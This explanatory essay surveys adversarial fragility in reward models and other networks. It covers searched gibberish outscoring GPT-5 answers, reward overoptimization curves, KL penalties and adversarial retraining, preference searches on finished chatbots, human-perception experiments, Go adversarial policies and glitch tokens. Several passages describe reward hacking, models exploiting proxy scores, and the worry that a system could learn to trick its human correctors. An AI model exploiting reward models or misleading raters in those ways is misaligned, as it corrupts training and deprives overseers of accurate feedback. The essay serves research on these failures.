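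Reward models also disagree with one another. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those on EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. Ignoring ties, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model and the users did so about 65% of the time. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The users' favorite was "Universe", which had an average rank of 320 among the reward models. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so the reward models don't account for the whole gap. But the disagreement among reward models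 suggests that any one model's top choice is partly an accident.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used token search. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", a search that started from a row of x's found "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" This is ungrammatical but recognizably a warm answer about love. For the worst thing ever, the search found a string that starts with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!" It names nothing bad and reads more like an attempt to impress a judge than an answer. Searches for the *lowest* scores mostly found code.

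A much harder search gave a stranger result. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, targeted an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to the earlier ranking. Their answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long. These are average scores over 100 prompts:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Gibberish found by search | +43.8 |
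| GPT-5's answer | +17.5 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 |

The searches produced eight gibberish answers for each prompt, and all 800 outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. One gibberish answer, made of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages, scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story. By the formula above, the average lead of 26 points implies odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish. A second reward model, built on Qwen, also scored gibberish found by search above GPT-5's answers, though by a smaller margin.

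The low score for random tokens shows that this reward model does not reward text just for being strange. It scores typical gibberish sensibly but is wildly wrong about rare examples, which is the kind of error that the 2ε proof rules out by assumption. The search could produce only text without linguistic meaning, so a readable answer might score even higher than the gibberish it found.

Length also affected the score oddly. In one version of the experiment, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored about +7 on average, and adding another 256 tokens of the same kind raised the score above +30. This jump looks more like a fault in the network than a learned concept of quality that differs from the human one, but a system that maximized the score would exploit it either way.

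### How the reference score falls while the proxy rises

Those searches look directly for the highest scores, whereas chatbot training moves toward them gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of that gradual optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human ratings, so they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold standard.

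The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This decline is *overoptimization*. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that developers use to train chatbots, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d), where d = √KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the average of log(P_new / P_old) over the new model's answers, where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to an answer. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and how much data it learned from.

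The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far as the peak. With the illustrative values α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 2.2 when d is 7.4, falls to 1.3 by d = 15, and is almost back to its starting value at d = 20.

Gao and colleagues also found overoptimization without reinforcement learning, when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the reference, and the same formula fitted the results well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

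These curves are good evidence that optimizing a learned proxy can be harmful, but they decline gradually, whereas in the example with junk plans almost everything was lost once the search was large enough to find junk. The language models in these experiments started from fluent text and moved away from it step by step, so they may never have produced anything close to Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, and the formula may not hold for such text. The gold standard is also a network, so the curves don't show any errors it shares with the proxy.

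Researchers still can't predict overoptimization precisely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the overoptimization curve depends on the amount of preference data, and it describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. Without such a law, developers can't easily calculate how much feedback they need before optimizing harder.

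### Limits and corrections during training

Developers usually subtract a multiple of KL from the reward, which penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point. This plays the same role for text as the roughness penalty does for images. The model that maximizes average reward minus λ·KL gives each answer y the probability

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

This has the same form as the formula for sampling good but realistic plans. With λ = 1, a lead of 26 points multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 260 billion. Gibberish found by search would then outnumber good answers only if the starting model already produced at least one such string per 260 billion good answers, which seems unlikely. But with λ = 0.1, the factor rises to about 10¹¹⁴. The protection therefore depends heavily on λ, and developers have a reason to lower it when they want to change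 a model's behavior a lot. Zhang and colleagues turned the penalty off for their search.

Even with a low λ, training may not find the gibberish. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the language model produces, so the model would have to produce a high-scoring string by chance, or reach one through a series of strings with gradually higher scores.

Another approach is to repair the reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly but others do not, on the idea that such disagreement often marks a mistake. Developers can then train the reward model on these answers so that it stops overrating them. The attacking model writes only natural language, so its answers are readable. Zhang and colleagues leave training on gibberish to future work, so we don't know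 how much of the weakness they found such training would remove. Comparing reward models also can't reveal a mistake that they all make.

Neither safeguard has to be perfect if people keep marking down overrated answers and retraining the reward model. The reward model then needs to be right only about the answers the language model currently gives, not about every possible string. On this view, a reward model that is easy to fool mainly means that people have to give more feedback. Gibberish is the easiest to catch, because any rater can see that a list of programming terms is not a story about a dog.

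The overoptimization formula gives a rough idea of how much this could help. With the same illustrative values, a single run to d = 20 gains almost nothing. Four runs to d = 5, each against a freshly corrected reward model, would gain 8.3 in total, or about 2.1 per run. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as accurate about the new answers as the first one was about the old ones.

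Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated correction of reward models on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for this kind of training. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the results depended on which version of the language model started each round, and with some versions, training often failed to recover from early overoptimization. As a remedy, researchers have discussed returning the language model to an earlier version whenever raters catch it exploiting the score, then repeating the training with the corrected reward model. This would be slower, but the language model would keep nothing it had learned from the mistake.

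People disagree about how much feedback this takes. A modest amount is enough if one correction fixes every answer with the same fault, and optimists expect larger models to generalize better in this way. If each exploit needs its own correction, raters may never catch up. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the main system may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick the people correcting it.

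The second possibility is worse, because attempts to correct the reward model then reinforce its errors. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which reward models overrate answers that are too long or flattering, or that only appear correct to readers. Suppose a chatbot writes a proof with a subtle gap and the rater approves it. The reward model then learns to rate such proofs highly, and every further approval strengthens the error. Gibberish is the most startling product of these searches, but while people supervise training, it is probably less dangerous than a readable answer with an error nobody notices.

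### What finished models prefer

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, but the finished chatbot need not contain anything like that score. The chatbot learned from the answers it produced during training, and nearly all of those were readable. So a reward model that scores some gibberish highly doesn't imply that the chatbot also ranks gibberish highly. To find out what a finished chatbot ranks highest, researchers have to run the search on the chatbot itself.

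Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, ran such a search. They first showed a model pairs of "experiences", such as transcripts of conversations, and asked which had made it happier. Then they fitted a utility to the choices. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains that each option gets an average value μ and a spread σ. In the standard form of this model,

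P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To find the extremes, Ren and colleagues searched for inputs that would win such comparisons. Ren told the journalist Catherina Gioino (2026), for *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the model's choice between A and B was the only thing they optimized.

The winning text is readable: for Qwen 2.5 72B, it describes warm sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose such a string over saving a human life. The winning images look like colorful static to people. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), an unsigned walkthrough of the study, reports that the image in one search outscored the best natural picture after about 75 of 500 steps. When a model ranked the finished images alongside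 644 written descriptions, it placed them above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

The difference between the humanlike text and the alien images may come entirely from how each was found, so the results don't show that models have humanlike preferences in text and alien ones in pictures. Ren and colleagues found the text by reinforcement learning, which normally starts from a model that already writes fluently, but they found the images by adjusting pixels directly. The blogger theposthumanist adds in *When Will Enough Be Enough?* that the search that produced the readable text required a plausible situation, and that without this requirement the text looked "alien". If so, the text and image results fit the same pattern as feature visualization, where the results are strange unless the search includes a preference for realism.

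The models describe the static as showing ordinary subjects, such as kittens, baby pandas, and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. If these descriptions accurately report what the models detect, the models rate highly much the same subjects as people do, but differ from people in which images they classify as, for example, a kitten. The images also make the models' writing more cheerful in general, so the pleasant descriptions may be partly a side effect. In either case, an AI that chose pictures by this measure would choose static.

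*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that the images have little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. This is expected if the images are harmless artifacts, but it could also happen if each model's concepts diverge from human meaning in a different way. Models' choices between ordinary tasks look much more sensible. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks that they then had to perform, and found that the models preferred well-written prompts.

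Williams argues that tests like Ren and colleagues' do not adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play. The fragility argument doesn't depend on whether models feel anything, but role-play matters to it because a model that answers as a helpful assistant would may be describing a character. The static would then maximize the character's reply, not a goal that the model acts on. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a similar doubt when he spoke to Gioino. Even if a model sincerely reported which experience made it happier, we would not learn which outcome it considers best for people.

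Some of the results go beyond answers to the question that the search optimized. The walkthrough reports that the static raised models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale. In another test, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B chose repeatedly among four unlabeled options, one of which led to the optimized images. Over 100 rounds, it chose that option 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. So the preference can affect what a model does as well as what it reports, at least when the model is choosing what to look at next. A model planning a task for someone else might choose by a standard unrelated to these preferences.

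## Human counterparts, and networks trained to resist search

Defenders of the artifact reading say people have weak points too, and that we would know of more if anyone could search a brain as thoroughly as a network. Researchers can't compute the gradient of a person's judgment, but they can run the search on a network and show people the inputs it finds. Most of these experiments use images, and most show a real but small effect on people.

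### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for changes to photographs that would fool ten image networks at once, reasoning that these would be more likely to fool a person too. They also gave some of the networks a filter that imitated how the eye's vision blurs away from the center of gaze. The search could alter each pixel by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale, which is visible but leaves a cat or spider easy to recognize.

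Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashing patterns that interrupt visual processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same alteration added upside down, which damages the image about as much but rarely fools a network.

People made more mistakes with the real alteration than with the upside-down version. On cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the real one. A later paper by an overlapping team, which seems to use the same 38 people, reports an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points. The altered pictures fooled two networks not used in the search between 57% and 89% of the time.

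Another condition tested whether the alterations do more than make pictures harder to see. Participants might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They picked the targeted animal more often than chance, so the alterations also steered their choices. But this bias was significant only in their quicker responses, and Elsayed and colleagues say the altered pictures generally don't fool people with unlimited time to look.

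### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a way to detect the influence of image alterations on people even when they have unlimited time to look. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for example of an omelet, and asked which looked more like a cat. Because both versions show the same omelet, any consistent preference must come from the alterations.

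Three such experiments had between 389 and 396 participants each. People chose the version the networks favored roughly 53% to 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing, averaged over alterations of 2 to 16 steps per pixel. In one experiment, the same pair of pictures appeared with two different questions, and people's choices shifted with the question. That is hard to explain if they were just picking the sharper or less damaged picture.

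With the smallest alteration in that experiment, 2 steps out of 255, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. A network that had not helped to make the pictures agreed on 85.3%, which exceeds chance by about 18 times as much as the human figure does. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would lower the human figure, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

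In a direct comparison of network types, people preferred pictures made with a self-attention network, a design borrowed from language models, over those made with a more traditional convolutional one. The self-attention network relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, and its changes to the pictures tended to follow the edges of objects. This suggests that part of the effect on people comes from changes to things they normally look at, such as outlines, rather than from hidden patterns that people and networks both happen to respond to.

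### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out how a fooled network labeled an image. They ran eight experiments without a time limit, mostly with 200 online participants each. Several used the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, which look like abstract patterns or static. In the first experiment, people saw an image with two labels, the network's and a random one, and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time.

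Later experiments made the task harder, and there Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. When people had to choose among 48 labels, 88% of them did. That sounds like strong agreement between people and machines, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that two matches in 48 tries were enough to count. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network. Not one of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement:

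| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess the wrong digit a network saw | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 60% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance throughout, and Dujmović and colleagues think this is because people make educated guesses from color and rough shape. For example, someone choosing between "volcano" and "penguin" for a glowing orange curve would sensibly pick "volcano". To test this, they gave 100 people four labels that all fit the look of each image, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5%, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% among another 100 people who were given random alternatives.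 The network had been over 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels.

They also made static images of their own with a standard gradient method. People did no better than chance on these, and no single image produced significant agreement. Images that fooled many networks at once were no easier for people. Even where two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, a randomly chosen person and network agreed only about 10% of the time.

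Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier can't express that difference because it must choose a label from its list. They suggest that a network might make the same distinction if it could. That seems a fair defense of the network for calling the golden blob a bagel. It doesn't help much with static in which people can find nothing at all, where the criticism is most convincing.

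### Sentences that drive the brain's language network

Images are very different from gibberish prompts. The closest experiment on language is in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). The language network is a set of areas, mainly in the left half of the brain, that respond when people read or hear language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner, and the researchers fitted a simple formula to predict the strength of this response from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an older language model. They used the formula to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest.

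Three new people then read these sentences mixed in with the original ones. The response to the high-ranked sentences was 85.7% stronger than to ordinary ones, and the response to the low-ranked sentences was 97.5% weaker. In a second test, which presented each kind of sentence in blocks to four other people, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. The effects went in the same direction in both tests, but their size depended heavily on the procedure, and few people took part in either test. The scanner measured the response directly, so there was no forced choice.

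The sentences that drove the response most are odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Buy sell signals remains a particular." Those that suppressed it are plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." In general, the response was stronger when the language model gave a sentence a low probability, or when other people rated it as ungrammatical or implausible. Among ordinary sentences, the correlation between a sentence's log-probability and the brain's response was −0.30.

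Like unnatural prompts, the sentences that produce the strongest responses in the brain's language network are improbable text found by a search that used a language model, and they affect people who had no part in the search. But they consist of real words, readers can usually make some sense of them, and they don't make anyone give a particular answer. A stronger response may only mean that a sentence takes more work to read, which would not be evidence of a flaw in the reader's concepts.

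The search was also weak, because it took the top 250 of 1.8 million existing sentences, whereas a token search builds strings that nobody has written. Tuckute and colleagues tried something closer to token search with two participants. They started from random sentences and used the gradient to change them, often ending with something like a list of words. The strings designed to raise the response raised it by 57%, less than the existing sentences did in the main test.

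The strings the researchers designed to *lower* the brain's response failed to do so, probably because the formula that predicted a weak response had not been fitted on word lists. This is a small case of a search exploiting the errors of a proxy, here a model of people. It also shows the main difficulty with using such a model to look for gibberish that affects people. The search finds the model's weak points first, and people may not share them.

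### Training against the search

A better stand-in would share more of our weak points and have fewer of its own. For images, adversarial training seems to produce one. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training looks for network settings θ that make the average error L small on pictures x with labels y. Madry and colleagues instead minimize the error on the worst altered version of each picture:

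minimize over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

To approximate the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, the program changes the picture slightly to raise the error, pulls it back if it has moved further than ε from the original, and repeats. It then trains the network on the resulting picture with the original label. This takes a larger network than ordinary training, because the boundary between two classes now has to avoid a ball around each picture instead of a single point.

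*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a classifier of handwritten digits that was trained to resist attack. It held up well until the attacker could make changes of length about 4, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. That is roughly three times the distance at which Gilmer and colleagues found errors in an ordinary network. Changes that large no longer looked like noise. The attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4, or removed the left side of an 8 to make a 3, much as a person would.

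This roughly matches the artifact reading's prediction that the errors left after adversarial training are harder to find and look more sensible. But some of the altered digits still contained specks with no apparent meaning, and Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack, including some that use no gradients, could still succeed. Digits are also among the easiest images to classify.

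### Changes that work on robust networks and on people

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether image changes found by searching against a robust network also work on people, as they should if the network responds to images roughly as we do. The study used color photographs of animals and four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training against changes of length 1, 3 or 10. The researchers then searched for changes of length up to 30.

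Each of these pictures consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of length 30 alters a typical number by about 8% of its range. Two photographs from the same collection are usually about 130 apart. Random changes of length 30 did not affect people's judgments.

Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no flashing pattern afterward, and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes that the search found using the ordinary network hardly affected their answers. When the search used the network trained against changes of length 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the search aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the change, had no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800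 milliseconds made little difference to how often people misidentified the original animal.

These effects are far larger than those in the other image experiments and begin to approach the effects on networks. People still needed a change about twice as large as the robust network did for the same disruption. More adversarial training didn't always make a network better at finding changes that affect people. Changes found with the network trained at length 10 disrupted people's judgments less than those found with the network trained at length 3.

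Gaziv and colleagues' pictures really do look like the new animal, so I don't think they show that people have adversarial examples almost as badly as machines do. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their participants were wrong, because the same people would have recognized the cat if they had looked longer. But when a dog has acquired the features of a frog and both the network and the viewer call it a frog, it isn't obvious that either has made a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures do show that a picture has to change surprisingly little before it looks like something else.

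On this reading, the experiment is good evidence about the *network*. Its concept of a frog matches ours well enough that a search for froggier pictures ends in something people recognize, whereas with an ordinary classifier it would end in static. Even when the search started from random noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, though the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. This partly answers Soares's challenge about the "faciest possible thing", but the search had a limit on how far it could go, and people had only nine answers to choose from.

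### How far adversarial training has got

These results bear on Christiano's 2018 guess that adversarial training would probably work against altered images, given enough capacity and data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which accuracy without an attack is close to 100%. Their best network classified 74% of pictures correctly under attack, about 3 points better than the previous record.

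Their formulas predict that robustness will keep rising slowly and then level off at about 90%. To find out why, they showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human performance would also level off near 90%. In some of the pictures, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fit. So the last 10% or so may not be errors, because a network marked wrong on those pictures would be giving the same answers as people.

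These results partly support both sides of the 2018 exchange. The trend is in the direction Christiano predicted, and the projected limit is about where human judgment fails. But the gap between 74% and 90% consists of real mistakes, on tiny pictures with ten classes, after years of work by a large field. Bartoldson and colleagues consider it impractical to close that gap by scaling alone, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that more computing power wouldn't be enough. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, told a 2024 workshop that his field "got nowhere" in ten years and over 9,000 papers.

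Scale seems to make some errors less strange, even without adversarial training. When an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another, people go by shape 96% of the time. According to a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an image network with 22 billion parameters went by shape 87% of the time, well above earlier networks. Another commenter wondered whether this was due to size or the developers had aimed for it, and found it worrying that such a basic match with human vision took so much data.

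### Go programs and language models

The evidence from Go is less encouraging. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs can easily beat the attacker. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe.

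KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained a new attacker that won 91% of its games against the retrained program. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design, but new attackers still won most games. The programs lost through blunders that a human player would not make.

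After adversarial training, the digit classifier's remaining errors made sense to people, but KataGo's did not. One likely reason is that the classifier only had to resist small changes, while a Go attacker can steer the game toward any legal position. An AI that searches over plans is similarly unrestricted, so Go is the closer comparison for the fragility argument. The Go errors are also harder to dismiss as off-distribution nonsense, because every move is legal and the rules determine the winner.

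The evidence from language models is mixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models of many sizes and found that larger ones were not consistently harder to fool unless they had been trained against attacks. Larger models learned from fewer examples in this training. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often, whether or not the model had been trained against attacks. At every size studied, strengthening the attack took less computing power than strengthening the defense, though the trend suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage.

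### Whether human values have adversarial examples

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about AI safety, suggested in 2018 that human *values* have the same weakness. Adversarial examples led him to suspect that people's judgments are sensible only in a small region of possible situations and bad all around it, rather than wrong only in rare cases, like software with a few bugs, as he had previously assumed. If his suspicion is right, an AI that did whatever people approved of could still go badly wrong by creating situations, or presenting arguments, outside that region.

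Dai suggests that cults and conspiracy theories might be successful attacks by some people on the judgment of others, and that an ineffective charity with a moving appeal might exploit whatever part of the mind estimates how much good we are doing. These examples look nothing like gibberish. People found them without computing gradients, so a much stronger search might find worse ones.

Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people can stop and reason when a quick judgment feels wrong, and explicit reasoning has worked fairly well in environments very unlike the ones we evolved in. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment partly supports him, since its pictures mostly stopped working on people who had time to look. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but argued that sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, or we trust one so much that it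 overrides the other. A wrong argument can also be very persuasive, and thinking about it for longer may then make things worse.

One commenter raised a more basic objection, that a value system can't be wrong about itself. We call a network's answer an error because it conflicts with what people say or with the facts. If someone's values rank one strange outcome above another, it's unclear what that ranking could conflict with, since those values are the standard. The commenter also doubted that our rankings become random in alien situations. If asked to compare two outcomes we can't make sense of, we would more likely be indifferent, and if somebody then persuaded us to prefer one, that might be because we had learned something about the facts.

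Dai had no full answer, but he replied that some values do seem more arbitrary than others. Few people, for example, would want to keep a preference that they had only because a cosmic ray once hit their brain. He also thought that we value things as we picture them, not as they physically are, so an input can mislead us by corrupting the picture. In the charity example, the donor's wish to help is fine, but the donor misjudges how much the money helps.

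The objection is much weaker if we compare a person's judgment with the same person's judgment after more time, information and discussion. Elsayed and colleagues used a standard like this when they treated people's unhurried judgment of a picture as correct and their judgment after a 63-millisecond view as the mistake. An adversarial example for someone's values would then be a situation that a search selected because the person approves of it now, but that the person would reject on reflection. Such situations can exist without anyone's values being wrong about themselves. The objection still stands where reflection can lead to different judgments depending on which arguments a person hears first, because it's unclear which of those judgments should count as the person's own.

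Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and said he had worked on the problem himself. But he questioned how much the comparison with networks adds, because the remedies look very different. Developers can train a network on millions of its own mistakes, which isn't possible with a person.

### Why shared weak points are not safe ones

If a picture that fools a classifier also sways people, even slightly, the classifier is probably responding to something that human vision also uses. Breaking a network's concept by search is then weaker evidence that the concept is nothing like ours. The evidence for this overlap is good for robust image networks and weak for ordinary ones. There is hardly any for text, since none of these experiments found a string that is meaningless to people yet leads them to a chosen answer.

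But an error isn't harmless just because people make it too. People who review plans or correct reward models catch only the errors they can see, so the more weak points a network shares with them, the fewer of its errors they will catch.

People have some protection that a frozen network lacks, because they differ from one another, can take their time, and can ask someone else. Small effects can still matter when they reach many people. Veerabadran and colleagues measured a shift from 50% to 52%, which would change about 20,000 choices in a million. They tested judgments such as which picture looks more like a cat, and left open whether the same method could make a politician look more trustworthy.

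Gaziv and colleagues' experiment raises a further problem. The search ran entirely on a network, and it changed what people saw only when that network's concepts were close to theirs. Ordinary classifiers were useless for this purpose. An AI with more humanlike concepts should make fewer errors that baffle us, but if it were optimized to win our approval, it would also be better able to find the errors we make ourselves.

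## What models meet in ordinary training and use

Researchers found nearly all of these weak points, in both networks and people, by looking for them. Those who consider the unnatural prompts harmless artifacts argue that nobody would encounter the weak points otherwise, because users type ordinary language and models mostly write it.

### How improbable a searched prompt is

A rough calculation makes the best case for this reply. A string of n tokens with perplexity P has a probability of P⁻ⁿ under the model. On OPT-1.3b, Kervadec and colleagues measured average perplexities of about 400 for human templates and 30,300 for searched ones. For five tokens, the ratio of the two probabilities is

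(30,300 / 400)⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹,

so the searched prompt is about 2.5 billion times less probable. Even if a billion different strings of this kind worked, someone who wrote exactly as the model does would hit one of them about once in 25 trillion tries.

This is a simplification, because the measured strings included the subject's name as well as the template. The name comes first and is the same in both cases, so the whole difference must come from the template. Counting a two-token name would raise the ratio to about 14 trillion, so ignoring the name probably understates the gap. But these ratios use average perplexities, and the searched templates varied widely. The middle 95% had perplexities between 2,000 and 911,300, and at 2,000 the ratio is only about 3,000.

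A more serious problem is that the calculation measures how improbable a string is under the model, not how rarely people would enter it. The model's probabilities describe text like its training data, but users also paste in log files, code and product names.

### Tokens that a model barely saw in training

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found tokens that GPT models failed to repeat. While grouping the tokens of OpenAI's early GPT models by vector similarity, they noticed the same few odd tokens near the centers of unrelated groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, it output "distribute". For "TheNitromeFan", it output "182". A GPT-3 model's responses were stranger, including "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot", unrelated words spelled out, and statements that it couldn't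 hear the researchers.

They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. After a second check with ChatGPT, 374 tokens still caused trouble, and they classified 133 of these as truly weird. The other 241 were often pieces of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics", a correction a person might well make too.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered an explanation they called possible and partial. The vocabulary came from scraped web pages, where some usernames, game logs and fragments of shopping sites were common enough to become tokens. OpenAI then trained the models on more carefully selected text, which may have left those sources out. Training adjusts a token's vector mainly when the token appears, so the vectors of these tokens would have received little training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also gives this mismatch between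 the vocabulary's sources and the training text as the underlying mechanism. Researchers now call these strings *glitch tokens*, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents an automatic method for detecting under-trained tokens.

ChatGPT stopped reacting this way in February 2023, apparently because OpenAI patched it, but later models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested whole vocabularies, checking whether a model could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. About 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens and 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's failed at least one test. These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2023, because this definition is much broader and includes tokens whose letters the model merely miscounts.

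In one of their examples, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but if the user leaves out the space, it describes a game about building forts. Anyone could make this mistake, and a user who didn't know the product might believe the wrong answer because it sounds reasonable.

Tang and colleagues propose a way to repair glitch tokens. Their program looks for other tokens that spell the same text and gives the model those instead. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens without changing the models. So the models could often handle the content, as with the icon library, but a particular token was poorly connected to what they had learned.

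Glitch tokens support the artifact reading's explanation of the cause, since the concept itself seems to be intact. They also count against the claim that ordinary use never reaches such inputs, because people normally type usernames and product names. The harm is limited, however, because nobody selected these tokens for the answers they produce. Their errors are arbitrary, whereas a searched prompt reliably gives the answer someone wanted.

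### Gibberish in rewarded answers

Odd text also appears during reinforcement learning, when models learn from answers they wrote themselves. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a model that the company Zyphra trained to reason about mathematics, puzzles and code. Occasionally an unrelated token, such as a Tibetan character, interrupted the model's reasoning, which then mostly continued as if the token were not there.

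The interruptions seem to come from chance. A model writes by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. At the interruptions, the three most likely tokens typically had about 70% of the probability, and the rest was spread across a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens. Each stray token was extremely unlikely, but there were many of them, and the answers were long. If the chance of drawing any such token were 1 in 100,000 at each step, about 18% of 20,000-token answers would contain one. In the most degraded version of the model available to Washbourne and colleagues, their detector flagged 19.9% of answers. Excluding extremely unlikely tokens from the draw cut this to 0.1%.

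The stray tokens matter more once training rewards correct answers. For most of this training, an automatic program checked only whether the final answer was right. If it was, training raised the probability of the tokens that led to it, including any gibberish. Washbourne and colleagues say that gibberish is likely to reinforce itself in this way, which is a weaker claim than a measured increase. It is plausible because a check of the final answer alone does not favor clean reasoning.

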